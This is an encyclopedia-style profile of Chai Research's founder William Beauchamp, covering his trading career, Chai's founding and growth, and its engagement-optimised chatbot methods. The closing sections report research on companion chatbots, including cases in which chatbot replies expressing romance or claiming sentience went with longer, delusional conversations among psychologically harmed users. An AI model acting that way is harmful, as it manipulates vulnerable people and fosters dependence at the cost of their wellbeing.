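# William Beauchamp, co-founder of Chai Research

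## Education, trading career and the founding of Chai

William Beauchamp is a British entrepreneur and former algorithmic trader. He runs Chai Research, a company in Palo Alto, California, whose Chai app lets people create AI characters and talk to them. The name, which the company prints in capitals, combines "chat" and "AI". In *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), a company press release, Chai reported around 15 staff and revenue of more than $100 million a year.

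Chai's characters are companion chatbots, which are meant for continuing conversation, whereas assistants such as ChatGPT are mostly meant for finishing tasks. Each character runs on a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The model predicts what would plausibly come next in the conversation, and the user sees that prediction as a reply. A user-made bot is a character that a user defines with a name, a picture and a written description. The description goes into the model's input along with the conversation, so the model continues the text in character. Thousands of different characters can run on a single model because creating one requires no retraining.

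Most public information about Beauchamp's life before Chai comes from Beauchamp himself, in interviews and profiles published years apart. These accounts agree on the outline but differ on how Chai began.

### Cambridge, poker and the start in trading

Beauchamp comes from London and studied economics at Cambridge, graduating in 2012. In an early 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, he recalled playing poker throughout university and building up about $100,000. But according to *Seamless Capital*, on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, he made more than £100,000 before he got to Cambridge.

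His coursemates were going into quantitative trading, which uses mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. Beauchamp told Latent Space that he "did the maths" and concluded he would earn more trading his own capital than working for one of the big firms. When one of the hosts objected that $100,000 is not much to trade with, Beauchamp replied that being small helps. A market quirk that yields at most $100,000 a year would double the money in a $100,000 fund but return only 1% to a $10 million fund.

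Coruzant's *William Beauchamp*, an undated profile, gives a less flattering version, in which he applied to "a handful of respected firms to no avail" and then built his trading business out of a two-bedroom flat in South Kensington. The two accounts can both be true, since a graduate with no offers may well conclude that he is better off working alone. But the Coruzant version undercuts the impression that he chose to stay out of the industry. When Beauchamp described this choice to Latent Space, he did not say that he had turned down an offer. People rarely invent their own rejections, so the Coruzant detail is probably right and the later account probably leaves it out.

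According to Chat With Traders' *Ex-Poker Player Assembles Team to Conquer Sports Markets* (2021), a friend named George prompted Beauchamp to try strategies similar to those of high-frequency trading on betting exchanges. George had recently left a high-frequency trading firm, which used computers to make very many fast trades for small gains. The pair found several winning strategies, then George returned to financial markets and Beauchamp continued alone. According to the episode summary for The Digital Executive's *Tech Entrepreneur Building the Next Level of AI Chatbots*, Beauchamp worked at a trading firm before turning to horse racing, though this may be a garbled reference to his own firm.

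### Seamless Capital

The firm was Seamless Capital. Beauchamp taught himself Python and, by his account, spent his first three years after Cambridge building neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) to predict prices. He then hired friends from university, hired more when that went well, and formed a company once he had "run out of friends to hire". The published dates fit this reasonably well. Welcome to the Jungle dates Seamless to 2013, as a side project, and Companies House's *Company Overview for SEAMLESS GLOBAL LIMITED (09838664)* shows that the legal entity was incorporated on 23 October 2015.

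Beauchamp told Latent Space that the early work involved predicting "asset prices", but in 2021 the assets were mostly bets. Chat With Traders introduced Seamless as an algorithmic firm in sports markets, mainly Hong Kong horse racing but also football and tennis. The register partly supports this, listing the company's business as IT consultancy and "other sports activities". According to Chat With Traders, Beauchamp also sat on the board of Betconnect, a betting company.

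A betting exchange is an online market where customers bet against one another rather than a bookmaker. The odds move with supply and demand, much as share prices do, so a trader's methods carry over. If a racing model correctly gives a horse a 20% chance of winning while the odds pay out as if the chance were 15%, a £1 bet returns about £6.67 one time in five, or £1.33 on average before the operator's commission. The hard part is being right about the chances more often than other bettors, and staking enough to profit without moving the odds.

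Beauchamp told Latent Space that the trading company was making about £5 million a year with around 15 mathematicians and physicists from Oxford and Cambridge. It traded only the team's own money, so it had no outside investors to object to the risks. The Chat With Traders notes give the same headcount, with £50 million of annual turnover and a seven-figure profit. The two accounts are compatible, because turnover in betting usually means the total staked, but both come from the founder's side. The recruitment profile puts the company's value above £100 million, with no valuation to support it.

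Endole's *Seamless Global Limited*, a summary of company filings that ties this entity to the Seamless Capital brand, shows 12 employees and £1.29 million of assets against £3.74 million of liabilities at the end of October 2023, a shortfall of about £2.45 million. The filing neither supports nor refutes the £5 million figure, which rests on Beauchamp's word. The accounts do not report turnover, they date from some years after the period he was describing, and a trading business can hold its money in other entities or pay it out.

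Beauchamp ran Seamless and Chai at the same time for several years and left trading in the third quarter of 2024. He called it an exit, which could mean a sale, a handover or a winding down. Seamless was still active a year later.

### Turning to language models

Beauchamp dates the change of direction to his thirtieth birthday. He told Latent Space that Seamless was earning as much as anyone on the team would need but would never have much effect on the world. He said he could keep going and buy a yacht, but he felt that a founder with a talented team had a duty to put it to better use.

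Cryptocurrency was the obvious candidate, and Seamless already traded it. Beauchamp thought it was superb for gambling and getting around financial regulation, but saw little sense in its other uses. He expected that even success would get him into a lot of trouble, and he preferred to build something governments would not mind. Meanwhile, he had been trying out the language models that Google had released openly, and he remembers the first time a computer talked back to him as "a special moment". He read the research, including the scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power increase. He decided that enough was public for a small outsider to try.

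Beauchamp wanted to build a platform. He modelled it on YouTube, where anyone can post a programme without first persuading a studio to pay for it, and on Wikipedia, which he contrasted with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and its single body of commissioned experts. He thought that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk spoke about AI in the *Britannica* way, treating intelligence as one thing that would go to whoever had the most data, computing power and researchers. He considered this the view of people who had never done machine learning.

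His first reason was that, in his experience, the performance of a machine-learning system follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening out around human level. His examples were image recognition, speech recognition and self-driving cars, which were repeatedly predicted to be a year away. He considered the Go-playing program AlphaGo a rare exception. His second reason came from trading, which he regarded as an example of mature machine learning. No single trading company has all the data and all the researchers. Different firms specialise in high-frequency trading, slower strategies or shares, and they trade on a common marketplace. He expected AI to develop the same way, with small teams each building the best system for a particular purpose.

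The first reason looks weak at the end of 2026, now that language models have surpassed experts on many tasks. The second doesn't depend on the first, but Beauchamp's own arithmetic shows a flaw in the analogy with trading. Small trading firms survive partly because a market quirk worth $100,000 is too small to matter to a large fund. The value of a language model has no comparable limit, because its owner can serve the same model to any number of people for any number of purposes. Specialists in AI therefore need some advantage besides being small. Chai's advantage turned out to be its users, though it took a while to emerge.

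### From news bots to a therapist

The first version of Chai was a service for programmers. Anyone could send Chai a short Python script that took in text and returned text, and Chai would host and run it. Beauchamp compares this to what people now call agents.

Beauchamp wrote the first bot himself. It fetched popular stories from Reddit and passed them to an early language model, so that users could ask what was in the news. The models of the time were, in his words, "really, really dumb", and few people wanted to discuss the headlines with one. So he made a recipe bot, which would suggest an omelette if a user said there were eggs in the fridge, but nobody used it. He kept working on bots night after night, after finishing the day's trading work, but those for dad jokes, pub quizzes and fun facts were no more successful. He also lacked developers, because the programmers he knew thought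 chatbots were lame and refused to build on the platform.

Beauchamp's sister was then finishing college, and he suggested that she learn Python by making a bot, so she made a therapist bot. When he checked the next day, the app had 20 active users. They had been talking to the therapist bot and had spent an average of 20 minutes on the app.

Twenty people talking for twenty minutes each comes to less than seven hours of conversation. Beauchamp was also recalling it some four years later, as the turning point in a story he has had reason to improve. It is very thin evidence of what people in general want from AI, and it doesn't show whether the conversations did anybody good. It was still reasonable to act on. Every earlier bot had attracted almost nobody, so even a tiny group that stayed for twenty minutes stood out.

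Beauchamp concluded that a chatbot added little where good alternatives existed. Twitter was a more enjoyable way to get the news, and the *New York Times* already had a good recipe section. But in conversation, the bot replied immediately at any hour, and users could say anything without being judged. People also loved it when the AI complimented them. He began comparing the product to Instagram, which people open to look at other people, instead of Google. *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored, calls the discovery "serendipity", which fits Beauchamp's own account that he had set out to build a marketplace for useful little programs.

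He then went back to guessing what users wanted, but a Kanye West bot and characters modelled on influencers got no interest. He succeeded when he let users create the bots themselves. Programmers did not want to make this kind of AI but the people using it did, so Chai gave them the tools. It took GPT-J, an openly available language model with 6 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and let each user create a bot by writing a prompt, picking an image and choosing a name.

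Users made characters that Beauchamp says he would never have thought of. These included a playground bully, which started a category for people who enjoy an argument, and romantic archetypes he had not known existed. The users' ideas reached far more people than his own, which he says might have suited 1% of the population.

This was an altered form of the open platform he had wanted. It had many small builders, but they wrote characters, which all ran on the same model, GPT-J. Chai later invited outside developers to submit language models too, and had users rate them.

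### Who founded Chai, and when

Beauchamp founded Chai and runs it. US senators addressed him as its chief executive in an April 2025 letter to the company, which Senator Padilla's office (2025) published. It is unclear who else counts as a founder.

Chai said in two press releases, CHAI's *AI Boom* (2025) and another from July 2026, that Beauchamp "first started building CHAI with his sister in Cambridge UK in 2020". Beauchamp described a smaller role for her in his interview with Latent Space, saying that the platform already existed when he suggested she make a bot for it. Her bot changed the direction of the company, which may be why Chai's releases include her in the company's beginnings.

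Press reports name a different co-founder, Thomas Rialan. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) presents Chai's method for picking the replies that users are most likely to answer, and lists Rialan and Beauchamp last among its 14 authors. Machine learning papers often list senior people last, so Rialan's position is consistent with his being a co-founder. It would fit a head of engineering equally well, and the paper gives no job titles. Two other authors are affiliated with Seamless Capital, which supports Beauchamp's statement that he was running both companies at once.

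Companies sometimes give the title "co-founder", which is not a legal status, to an early colleague who joined after the start. Rialan was certainly at Chai by 2023, probably in a senior position. It is unclear whether he was there in 2020 or 2021, or why the company left him out of its later releases. Beauchamp says he was the only investor until Chai had about 100,000 daily users, by which point he had put in perhaps £2 million.

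Beauchamp told Latent Space in early 2025 that he had turned 30 four years before, which would put his decision to leave trading around the start of 2021. He also thought that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3 at the time, but GPT-3 became available to developers in mid-2020, so his memory is off by some months. A prototype in 2020 and a public service in 2021 would be consistent with most of the evidence.

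On its funding page, Chai says it launched in 2021 and passed 1 million users in early 2022. The most exact date is 31 March 2021, which Chai declared as the day of first use in a US trademark application of December 2023, reproduced on trademarkregistration.app's *CHAI* page. The declaration covers downloadable software as well as an online service, so it should refer to an app and not just a back end for programmers, but it is Chai's own statement. Chai relied on the same date in *Chai Research Corp. v. Ahmad Awais / Langbase* (2025), a Forum arbitration over the domain name chai.new. The panellist was unimpressed by the proof, since Chai had submitted only a screenshot of its website and a domain name registration as evidence of use.

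However, a timeline on another CHAI page dates the App Store launch to November 2022, "ahead of Character AI and ChatGPT". Character.AI, Chai's larger rival, had opened its website to the public that September, so the claim holds only as a comparison of phone apps. The November date is also hard to reconcile with a million users in early 2022, unless nearly all of them used Android or the web. In May 2025 the company wrote of its launch "three years ago", which also implies 2022.

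Apple's listing for CHAI's app identifies the seller as Chai Research Corp. but has no release date. Seamless appears in company registers, but no entry for Chai has turned up in the UK or US registers, so Chai's incorporation date and first directors are unconfirmed.

Chai most likely began as a prototype in 2020 and became a small public service in the spring of 2021. User-made bots probably followed some time after June 2021, because GPT-J did not exist before then. November 2022 may be the date of a new listing or a major new version. The project still seems to have been minor on 17 May 2021, seven weeks after the supposed launch, when the notes for Beauchamp's appearance on Chat With Traders described him as trading on horse races and did not mention Chai. Beauchamp says in a release from CHAI (2026) that he moved the company from the UK to Palo Alto in 2022 because he could find engineers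 there.

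## Chai's growth as a business, 2022 to 2026

Beauchamp told Latent Space that Character.AI's far greater funding was another reason for moving to Palo Alto. He had used about £2 million of his own money to get Chai to about 100,000 daily active users (people who open the app on a given day), but £2 million was not enough to compete with a company that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

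### The rivalry with Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI after leaving Google in 2021. Beauchamp remembers coming across its website and thinking that it looked just like Chai. He told Latent Space that he thinks the founders knew which AI app was the most popular when they left Google and "sort of built that".

He offered no evidence for this suspicion beyond the resemblance. His own dates count against it, since he places Chai's time as the top AI app in late 2022 or early 2023, more than a year after the two men set out on their own. Both had also been working on conversational AI for years. De Freitas helped create Meena, a chatbot for open-ended conversation that Google described in January 2020, and both men worked on its successor, LaMDA. In May 2021, before Chai had any user-made bots, Google demonstrated LaMDA by having it answer questions as the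 planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Character.AI could still have copied parts of Chai's design, but its founders did not need Chai for the idea of talking to a character.

Beauchamp's claim that Character.AI outspent him is better supported. He recalls that his team laughed at Character.AI's first version, but then Chai's users began to complain that Chai's AI was dumber. Chai was running a model with 6 billion parameters and spending, in his rough illustration, $1 million a year on computing for a million users. He reckoned that Character.AI could spend a hundred times as much. A larger model costs more to run per message, so users could notice the difference in funding in the replies.

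He concluded that this was a "Silicon Valley style" business, moved there and raised money. He may be misremembering the order of events, because Character.AI announced its $150 million round in March 2023, after Chai's move. Chai may have moved more because it needed engineers, which he cited in 2026.

In early 2025, Beauchamp estimated that Character.AI had about 5 million daily users, more than three times as many as Chai. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the bankruptcy court to stop the company from selling its users' chat histories, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026).

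### What slowed and drove growth in 2024

Chai's daily users roughly tripled in 2024, to 1.4 million. When Latent Space asked Beauchamp why the growth was uneven, he first described a problem with Firebase, Google's ready-made database and backend for apps. Chai had run on Google's cloud services since it had a single user, and it relied heavily on Firebase, which could no longer handle the load at around 500,000 daily users. Google's engineers told Chai that its usage was three times the maximum they would recommend for the product. Moving part of the load to other services took at least three painful months.

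The outages hurt Chai even after they ended. New users who opened a broken app left, which lowered Chai's retention, the share of new users still using the app after a set number of days. Beauchamp believes the app stores rank apps by retention, spending and star ratings. A bad week therefore pushed Chai down the rankings, fewer people came across it, and it had to regain its ranking slowly or pay for advertising.

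Chai's growth resumed around August 2024, when Character.AI's founders returned to Google. Beauchamp suspects, but does not know, that Character.AI then cut its advertising and that this "gave oxygen" to other apps.

He also credits faster testing of new models, which cut the wait for a result from 30 days to about three hours. He says Reddit users mostly preferred Character.AI until October 2024, when opinion flipped. According to Chai's website, the company also replaced its models that month with larger ones of 24 billion parameters and saw a surge in daily users. Faster testing may have helped Chai choose and tune those models. But users had been complaining about a small model, so the larger size alone could explain much of the change in opinion.

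Beauchamp says Chai had reached a million daily users without advertising when a new engineer introduced him to a former head of growth at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Chai hired him and began spending $20,000 a day on ads to find new users, and later $40,000. Beauchamp thought this was only half of what Character.AI or Talkie, a competing app from the Chinese company MiniMax, might be spending. He says the advertising took Chai from roughly doubling each year to tripling.

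At $40,000 a day, advertising costs $14.6 million a year, about two thirds of Chai's annualised revenue at the time. One of the hosts said Chai had spent $10 million on computing in 2024 and expected to triple that, and Beauchamp did not correct the claim. Advertising and computing together would cost nearly $45 million in 2025, before salaries and the app stores' commission. Chai's revenue that year was probably around $40 million, judging by the figures it announced during the year. If Chai kept to those plans, it probably lost money in 2025, although Latent Space called the business "remarkably profitable".

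That can be sensible if new users stay and pay. Chai said in November 2025 that it expected to earn back the cost of acquiring a customer in less than a year. But Beauchamp had described his users' loyalty as "not strong", since anyone bored with one app can try the other. The forecast therefore depends on Chai staying ahead.

### Revenue and users

Most of Chai's revenue figures are annualised, meaning that the company scales its current revenue up to a full year. For a growing company, this gives a higher figure than the revenue it actually received over the past twelve months. The first figure in the table came from Latent Space's hosts, and Beauchamp did not dispute it. The rest come from Chai's own announcements, starting with CHAI (2025) and including CHAI (2026).

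| Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | over $22 million | Latent Space |
| March 2025 | over $30 million | CHAI |
| End of October 2025 | $48 million | CHAI |
| End of 2025 | $58 million | CHAI |
| End of March 2026 | over $80 million | CHAI |
| July 2026 | over $100 million | PR Newswire |

The growth curve is plausible, but every figure in it came from the company or through its founder. The last figure is the least reliable, because CHAI's recruiting site gives a lower, undated one of $87 million annualised. The lower figure would fit the spring of 2026, between the last two rows, but it is odd that a company trying to impress engineers would not show its latest and highest number.

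Chai is also careless with growth rates. In May 2025 CHAI (2025) advertised revenue growth of 250%, ahead of Anthropic's 220%. The only revenue figures it gave were $18 million for 2024 and a projected $45 million for 2025. That is a 2.5-fold increase, or growth of 150%, which would put Chai behind Anthropic. Nearly a year later CHAI claimed to have tripled in each of the past three years, although Beauchamp had told Latent Space that revenue "over doubled" in 2024 and that the number of users had tripled.

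At least one of Chai's errors probably understates its growth. On its funding page, Chai reports growth since January 2024 from $20 million to $40 million in annualised revenue and from 800,000 to 2 million daily users. But if users tripled to 1.4 million during 2024, Chai had fewer than 500,000 at the start of that year, and its November 2025 release dated the $20 million to the beginning of 2025. The starting figures on the funding page are therefore probably from later than January 2024. This looks more like sloppiness than an attempt to mislead, but it is a reason not to rely on any single number.

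Chai's reported user count has not grown with its revenue. Chai reported 2 million daily users in 2025, alongside revenue of $40 million, and still lists 2 million on its recruiting site next to the $87 million. Either the count is out of date, or Chai now earns more than $40 a year per daily user, up from $20. The second explanation has some support, because Chai says the much larger models it introduced in December 2025 raised both revenue and the time people spent in the app by 25%.

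### Investors and advertised valuations

Chai says it has raised over $55 million in total from outside investors. On its funding page, it names two individuals, PayPal co-founder Ken Howery and Bill Elmore, a founder of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital. It also names two companies, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

Both companies also supply Chai. Chai began renting processors from CoreWeave in 2023, and AMD's chips have handled more than half of its users' traffic since September 2025. A supplier that invests in a customer may get part of the money back as sales, so its investment is weaker evidence of the customer's value than the same sum from an investor that sells it nothing. Chai has described these partnerships as a source of "compute and capital", without breaking down the total.

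Only one of Chai's public valuations, $450 million, appears to come from a sale of shares. Such a valuation means more than others because investors have paid a price that implies it. In its May 2025 release, Chai gave $450 million as its last valuation, from 16 months earlier. That points to January 2024, the month of its first strategic funding round, so investors in that round probably agreed to the figure, though this relies on Chai's own account.

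The higher valuation figures come from multiplying Chai's revenue. In the same release, Chai said it was "on track" for a $1.4 billion valuation in 2026. It multiplied the $45 million of revenue it hoped for by about 30, and said it had no plans to start another funding round. In April 2026, Chai advertised "talks of $2.4B valuation" in a headline. The text below the headline showed that this was an estimate based on Chai's revenue and growth rate, and the figure is exactly 30 times $80 million. Chai did not name anyone who had offered to buy shares at that price. AMD and CoreWeave did invest in 2025, but Chai has not published the valuation for those investments.

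Investors sometimes pay thirty times revenue for a company they expect to keep growing very fast. Character.AI, the closest comparable company, lost about 99% of its value in a little over two years. Beauchamp recalled its valuation as almost $3 billion, and in December 2026 Character.AI announced that the winning bid for its platform at the bankruptcy auction was a little over $32 million. A forced sale brings in less than an ordinary one, and Chai was growing when it made its estimates, but Character.AI's fall still shows the risk of relying on such a high multiple.

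### A small staff and a demanding office

Chai has stayed tiny throughout. In March 2025 it had 12 employees, all engineers, and said it made $2.5 million in revenue per employee. That August, in a job advertisement titled *AI Engineer* (2025), Chai set a goal of growing from 12 engineers to 50 within 18 months. Nearly a year later it had only about 15 staff. Beauchamp likes to hire people who have already done something unusual. The examples he gave Latent Space included an engineer who started university at about 15 and another who had made $100,000 trading sneakers, roughly what Beauchamp says he made at poker.

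Beauchamp is open about how hard he expects his employees to work. He told Latent Space that an employee once said a task would not get done because of "PTO on Friday". Beauchamp knew this meant paid time off but asked, "what is PTO?" Four weeks later the employee had left the company, though Beauchamp did not make clear whether he had fired them.

His defence was that people may take a day off but keep their responsibilities, so they should finish the work on Thursday or come in on Saturday. He said he objected to using leave as an excuse. He guessed that 90% of people would think the job sounded terrible, and advised them not to apply. That gives applicants fair warning, but his defence does not address the obvious problem that leave an employee must make up for on Saturday is not really leave.

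By April 2026, Chai was describing a less demanding schedule to recruits. It gave the usual hours as nine to five on weekdays plus Saturday morning, all in the Palo Alto office, with daily performance reviews. It set no fixed holiday allowance but said most engineers took around 20 days a year. The long hours had not gone away, however. In July, while Apple was reviewing the app, Beauchamp told PR Newswire with evident pride that the whole team had worked from 9am to 9pm on a Saturday to finish a safety update.

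In return, Chai pays a lot. In August 2023 CHAI (2023) advertised packages of more than $875,000 for AI researchers, with $400,000 in salary and $475,000 in equity, so more than half of the offer depended on what Chai's shares would eventually be worth. In *Hiring in Palo Alto*, it now promises every successful candidate salary and cash bonus totalling at least 1.5 times their existing total pay, so an engineer on $300,000 would get at least $450,000. CHAI (2026) publicised the same 50% increase in a press release on 2 October 2026.

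Chai attributes its preference for cash pay to its founding team's background in trading. Cash also spares recruits from guessing what shares in a private company are worth. Those who want stock can exchange part of their salary for it.

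## Beauchamp's case for letting users judge the AI

Chai can run on so few engineers partly because its users do much of the work of judging its AI. Beauchamp thinks this is also the right way to build AI. He told Latent Space in early 2025 that "the humans know what they want", and he would rather ask them than guess.

### The argument against test scores

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Beauchamp objects that a benchmark covers only part of what the developer cares about. Engineers improve the score on that part, and once models answer nearly every question correctly, somebody has to write a new benchmark. Asking people which of two replies they prefer avoids this, because the question never goes out of date. Chai had about one and a half million people a day to ask, so he called it "feedback rich", by analogy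 with companies that are rich or poor in processors.

Beauchamp's best evidence is a feature that excited him but that most users ignored. Around mid-2023, Chai spent three months adding voice to the app. When the company compared users who had the feature with users who did not, it found no difference in any of its metrics, and the team spent a week looking for a bug that didn't exist. Only 10 to 15% of users pressed the voice button, and they used it 10 to 15% of the time, so the feature changed about 2% of the experience. Chai dropped it. Beauchamp still says the voices were great, and a panel of experts might well have agreed with him.

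He wants users to make the AI as well as rate it. He says "middle-aged men in Silicon Valley" now decide what a chatbot should say and what counts as funny or boring. Chai's users already write the characters, but he estimated that a name, a picture and a prompt were about 1% of what they could contribute. He thought they should be able to train the models too. He said Chai would not be finished until an outside team was spending $100 million a year on content for it, as he imagines the video-maker MrBeast does for YouTube. In an April press release on PRUnderground (2026), Chai still described its mission as letting people create their own AI and share it.

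Beauchamp also believes the result is good for people. He says that after 40 minutes of swiping through TikTok he feels lazy and thinks he has achieved nothing, but that talking to an AI leaves no such remorse because it involves taking part. He adds that users with eating disorders say the AI helps them, and that users with depression say it gets them through rough patches. He concludes that there is "something intrinsically healthy" about it.

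He cited no survey for the claim about regret, which seems to come mostly from his own experience. The users' reports are probably sincere, but a founder hears mainly from people who like the product enough to write in, and rarely from those who felt worse and left. There is better evidence that some chatbots can help with these conditions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell significantly more among those who used a generative therapy chatbot than among those on a waiting list. However, that chatbot was made for therapy, and Chai selects its replies for a different purpose.

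### How Chai turns chats into scores

Chai's method starts with signals from ordinary use of the app. After each reply, a user either answers or stops, and can also press a button to get a different reply. The app also asks for a star rating on about 5% of replies. For the 2023 paper that Beauchamp co-wrote, Irvine and colleagues collected 50 million partial conversations with these signals attached, without paying anyone to label them.

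They tried three ways of judging whether a reply was engaging, meaning that it kept people using the app. The first was whether the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and requiring two worked best. The second was whether the user kept the reply instead of asking for a new one. The third was the user's star rating.

Chai then used these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. It takes in the recent conversation and a candidate reply, and estimates how likely the user is to respond well. The reward model can be far smaller than the model that writes the replies. In the main experiments, a reward model with 124 million parameters scored the output of a model with 6 billion.

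When a user sends a message, the main model generates several replies instead of one. The reward model scores them all and the app sends only the best, a procedure called rejection sampling. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the candidate replies, the app sends

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; R(x, y_i),$$

which means the reply $y_i$ with the highest score $R(x, y_i)$.

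To see why this helps, suppose that one reply in ten is good and that the draws are independent. The chance of getting at least one good reply is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, with four draws and $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, with 16. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model's replies to the same message tend to be similar. A good reply also helps only if the reward model gives it the top score.

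Generating each extra reply takes computing time. Irvine and colleagues found that going from 4 replies to 16 made conversations about 14% longer, but that each added second of delay made them about 3% shorter. They settled on four, and Chai Research's *Strategic Round II* dates the launch of a best-of-four system to March 2023. By early 2025, Beauchamp was saying that Chai generated 16. The app shows each reply all at once, rather than word by word as many chatbots do, because Chai cannot score a reply until it is complete.

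### What the 2023 experiments found

Irvine and colleagues tested the reward model on live users, comparing groups of 10,000 new daily users with and without it. Their main result was that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The retention figure is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would have been using the app on day 30 without the reward model, about 13 would be with it.

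A detailed 30-day experiment supports the retention figure. The 70% is harder to trace. The largest gain the paper reports outside its abstract is 54%, and that includes a switch to a better main model. The 70% may come from multiplying the 50% gain from the best training data by the 14% gain from using 16 replies, which gives roughly that number. The published paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers and a note to add a line of discussion. The main effect is not in doubt, because the gains are large and recur across several experiments, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

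Three versions of the reward model, each predicting something different, ran side by side for 30 days. The changes below are relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that people disliked barely changed how long they talked, but it produced twice the gain in users who were still around a month later. Chai's own data therefore showed in 2023 that how long users talk is different from whether they want to come back. The abstract obscures this difference by attributing the 30% rise in retention to 70% longer conversations, when the system that achieved that rise lengthened them by 17%.

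Star ratings, the only signal in which users state their opinion directly, were less useful. Users gave 84% of rated replies the full four stars, and training on the ratings lengthened conversations by at most 10%. Chai got its big gains by predicting what users would do. "Letting users judge" overstates the users' role in this, since Chai's staff still decide which behaviour counts as approval.

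### Chaiverse and blending

Beauchamp's plan to let outsiders build the AI led to Chaiverse, a service where anyone could submit a language model. Chai hosted the model and sent it some of the app's traffic. Users saw two replies from different models and picked the better one. After about 5,000 replies, Chai had enough votes to give the model an Elo score, a type of rating also used in chess. The score rises when a model wins a comparison, and rises more when it beats a strong opponent.

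According to Beauchamp, the bottom 80% of submissions were useless. Newcomers nearly always scored badly, tried one theory after another without improving, and then suddenly found something that worked. Chai paid contributors more than $100,000 but found that the money did not make them submit more often. It mostly let them rent or buy hardware. One contributor, aged about 17, spent a $1,000 payment on a computer and sent Chai a photograph of it.

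These quick votes are a narrower measure than a month-long retention test, because someone choosing between two replies can tell which is funnier but not which model would still be worth talking to in four weeks.

Chaiverse's *Crowdsourcing AGI* describes combining the specialist models with a router, a program that picks the most suitable model for each message. Beauchamp told Latent Space that routing had turned out expensive and not much of an improvement. Chai preferred blending, which picks a model at random. If one model is smart and another is funny, sending half the messages to each gives the user a partner that seems both smart and funny.

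Lu, Liu and colleagues, with Beauchamp as the last-named author, tested this in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024). For each reply, they chose at random among three models, two with 6 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other two models' replies, so their styles blended. Over 30 days, the blend had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper puts at 175 billion parameters, while using about a twentieth of the computing.

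The comparison with GPT-3.5 was not quite fair. The three small models had extra training on conversations and a reward model choosing their replies, and the paper mentions neither for GPT-3.5. The better evidence for blending is that the blend kept users more engaged than any of the three models did alone, since they all had these same advantages. The paper gives the size of its user groups as at least 10,000 in the text but 5,000 under a chart.

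Lu and colleagues concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". They instead propose the average time users spend in the app.

The models in both papers are tiny by current standards, and Chai has since moved to much larger ones, contrary to the advice in the second paper's title. Blending may still help, and Chai Research's *AI Post Training* advertises a 30% improvement in retention from it, but it did not replace larger models. In March 2026, Chai dedicated more than 5,000 processors to refining its models after their initial training, according to PRUnderground's *Chai AI Research, 5,000+ GPU Cluster and Regulatory Compliance* (2026).

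Chai's aim has changed less than its hardware. In a June 2025 release carried by the broadcaster WFMJ, the company announced a model that beat ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek in engagement on phones. Engagement is an odd way to compare a model with assistants, because someone who gets an answer and closes the app after a minute has been well served.

### Whether longer use means benefit

People keep doing many things that do them no good, so their continued use of a chatbot doesn't prove that it helps them. Beauchamp himself gave an example when he told Latent Space that he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to use swear words, because users like it when the AI swears. He then asked whether such a gain was a real improvement or a superficial one.

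It was the right question, but it damages his case, because if a few swear words can raise the ratings that much, the ratings can drift from the real aim just as test scores do. His answer was to keep making human feedback more robust. But to notice that the swearing was superficial, someone had to judge what the ratings were for, and that couldn't be learned from the ratings themselves. Chai did use separate tests for its safety filter.

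One of the hosts also objected that a single ranking lumps together people who want role-play, therapy and sexual content. Beauchamp replied that tastes are surprisingly similar, so optimising for everyone at once works well. That may be true of jokes, but it is much less reassuring about harm, because a reply that amuses 999 people and badly hurts one will still win the vote.

Independent research on companion chatbots gives some support to each side. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a rival companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the study found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or the effect on relationships. The chatbot was also not especially hard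 to stop using. Of those who answered a survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

This is some evidence against the claims that companion chatbots cure loneliness or hook everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about Chai's regular users, because the participants were paid volunteers who had not sought out a companion, and Beauchamp puts a typical Chai session at 90 minutes. A study of this size could also miss a modest effect, or a large effect on a few people.

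Guingrich and Graziano also describe a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT. Those who talked for longer tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend more on the chatbot. The associations were small, and loneliness could have caused the longer use, since lonely people have more reason to keep talking.

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people. Chatbot use had harmed all 19 psychologically, according to them or their families, and their chats showed signs of delusion. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

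The study cannot show how common such cases are, because it included only people who reported harm. It also cannot show that romance caused the longer chats, since someone already absorbed in a conversation is more likely both to declare love and to keep typing. Among messages whose model was known, most came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the study did not examine Chai.

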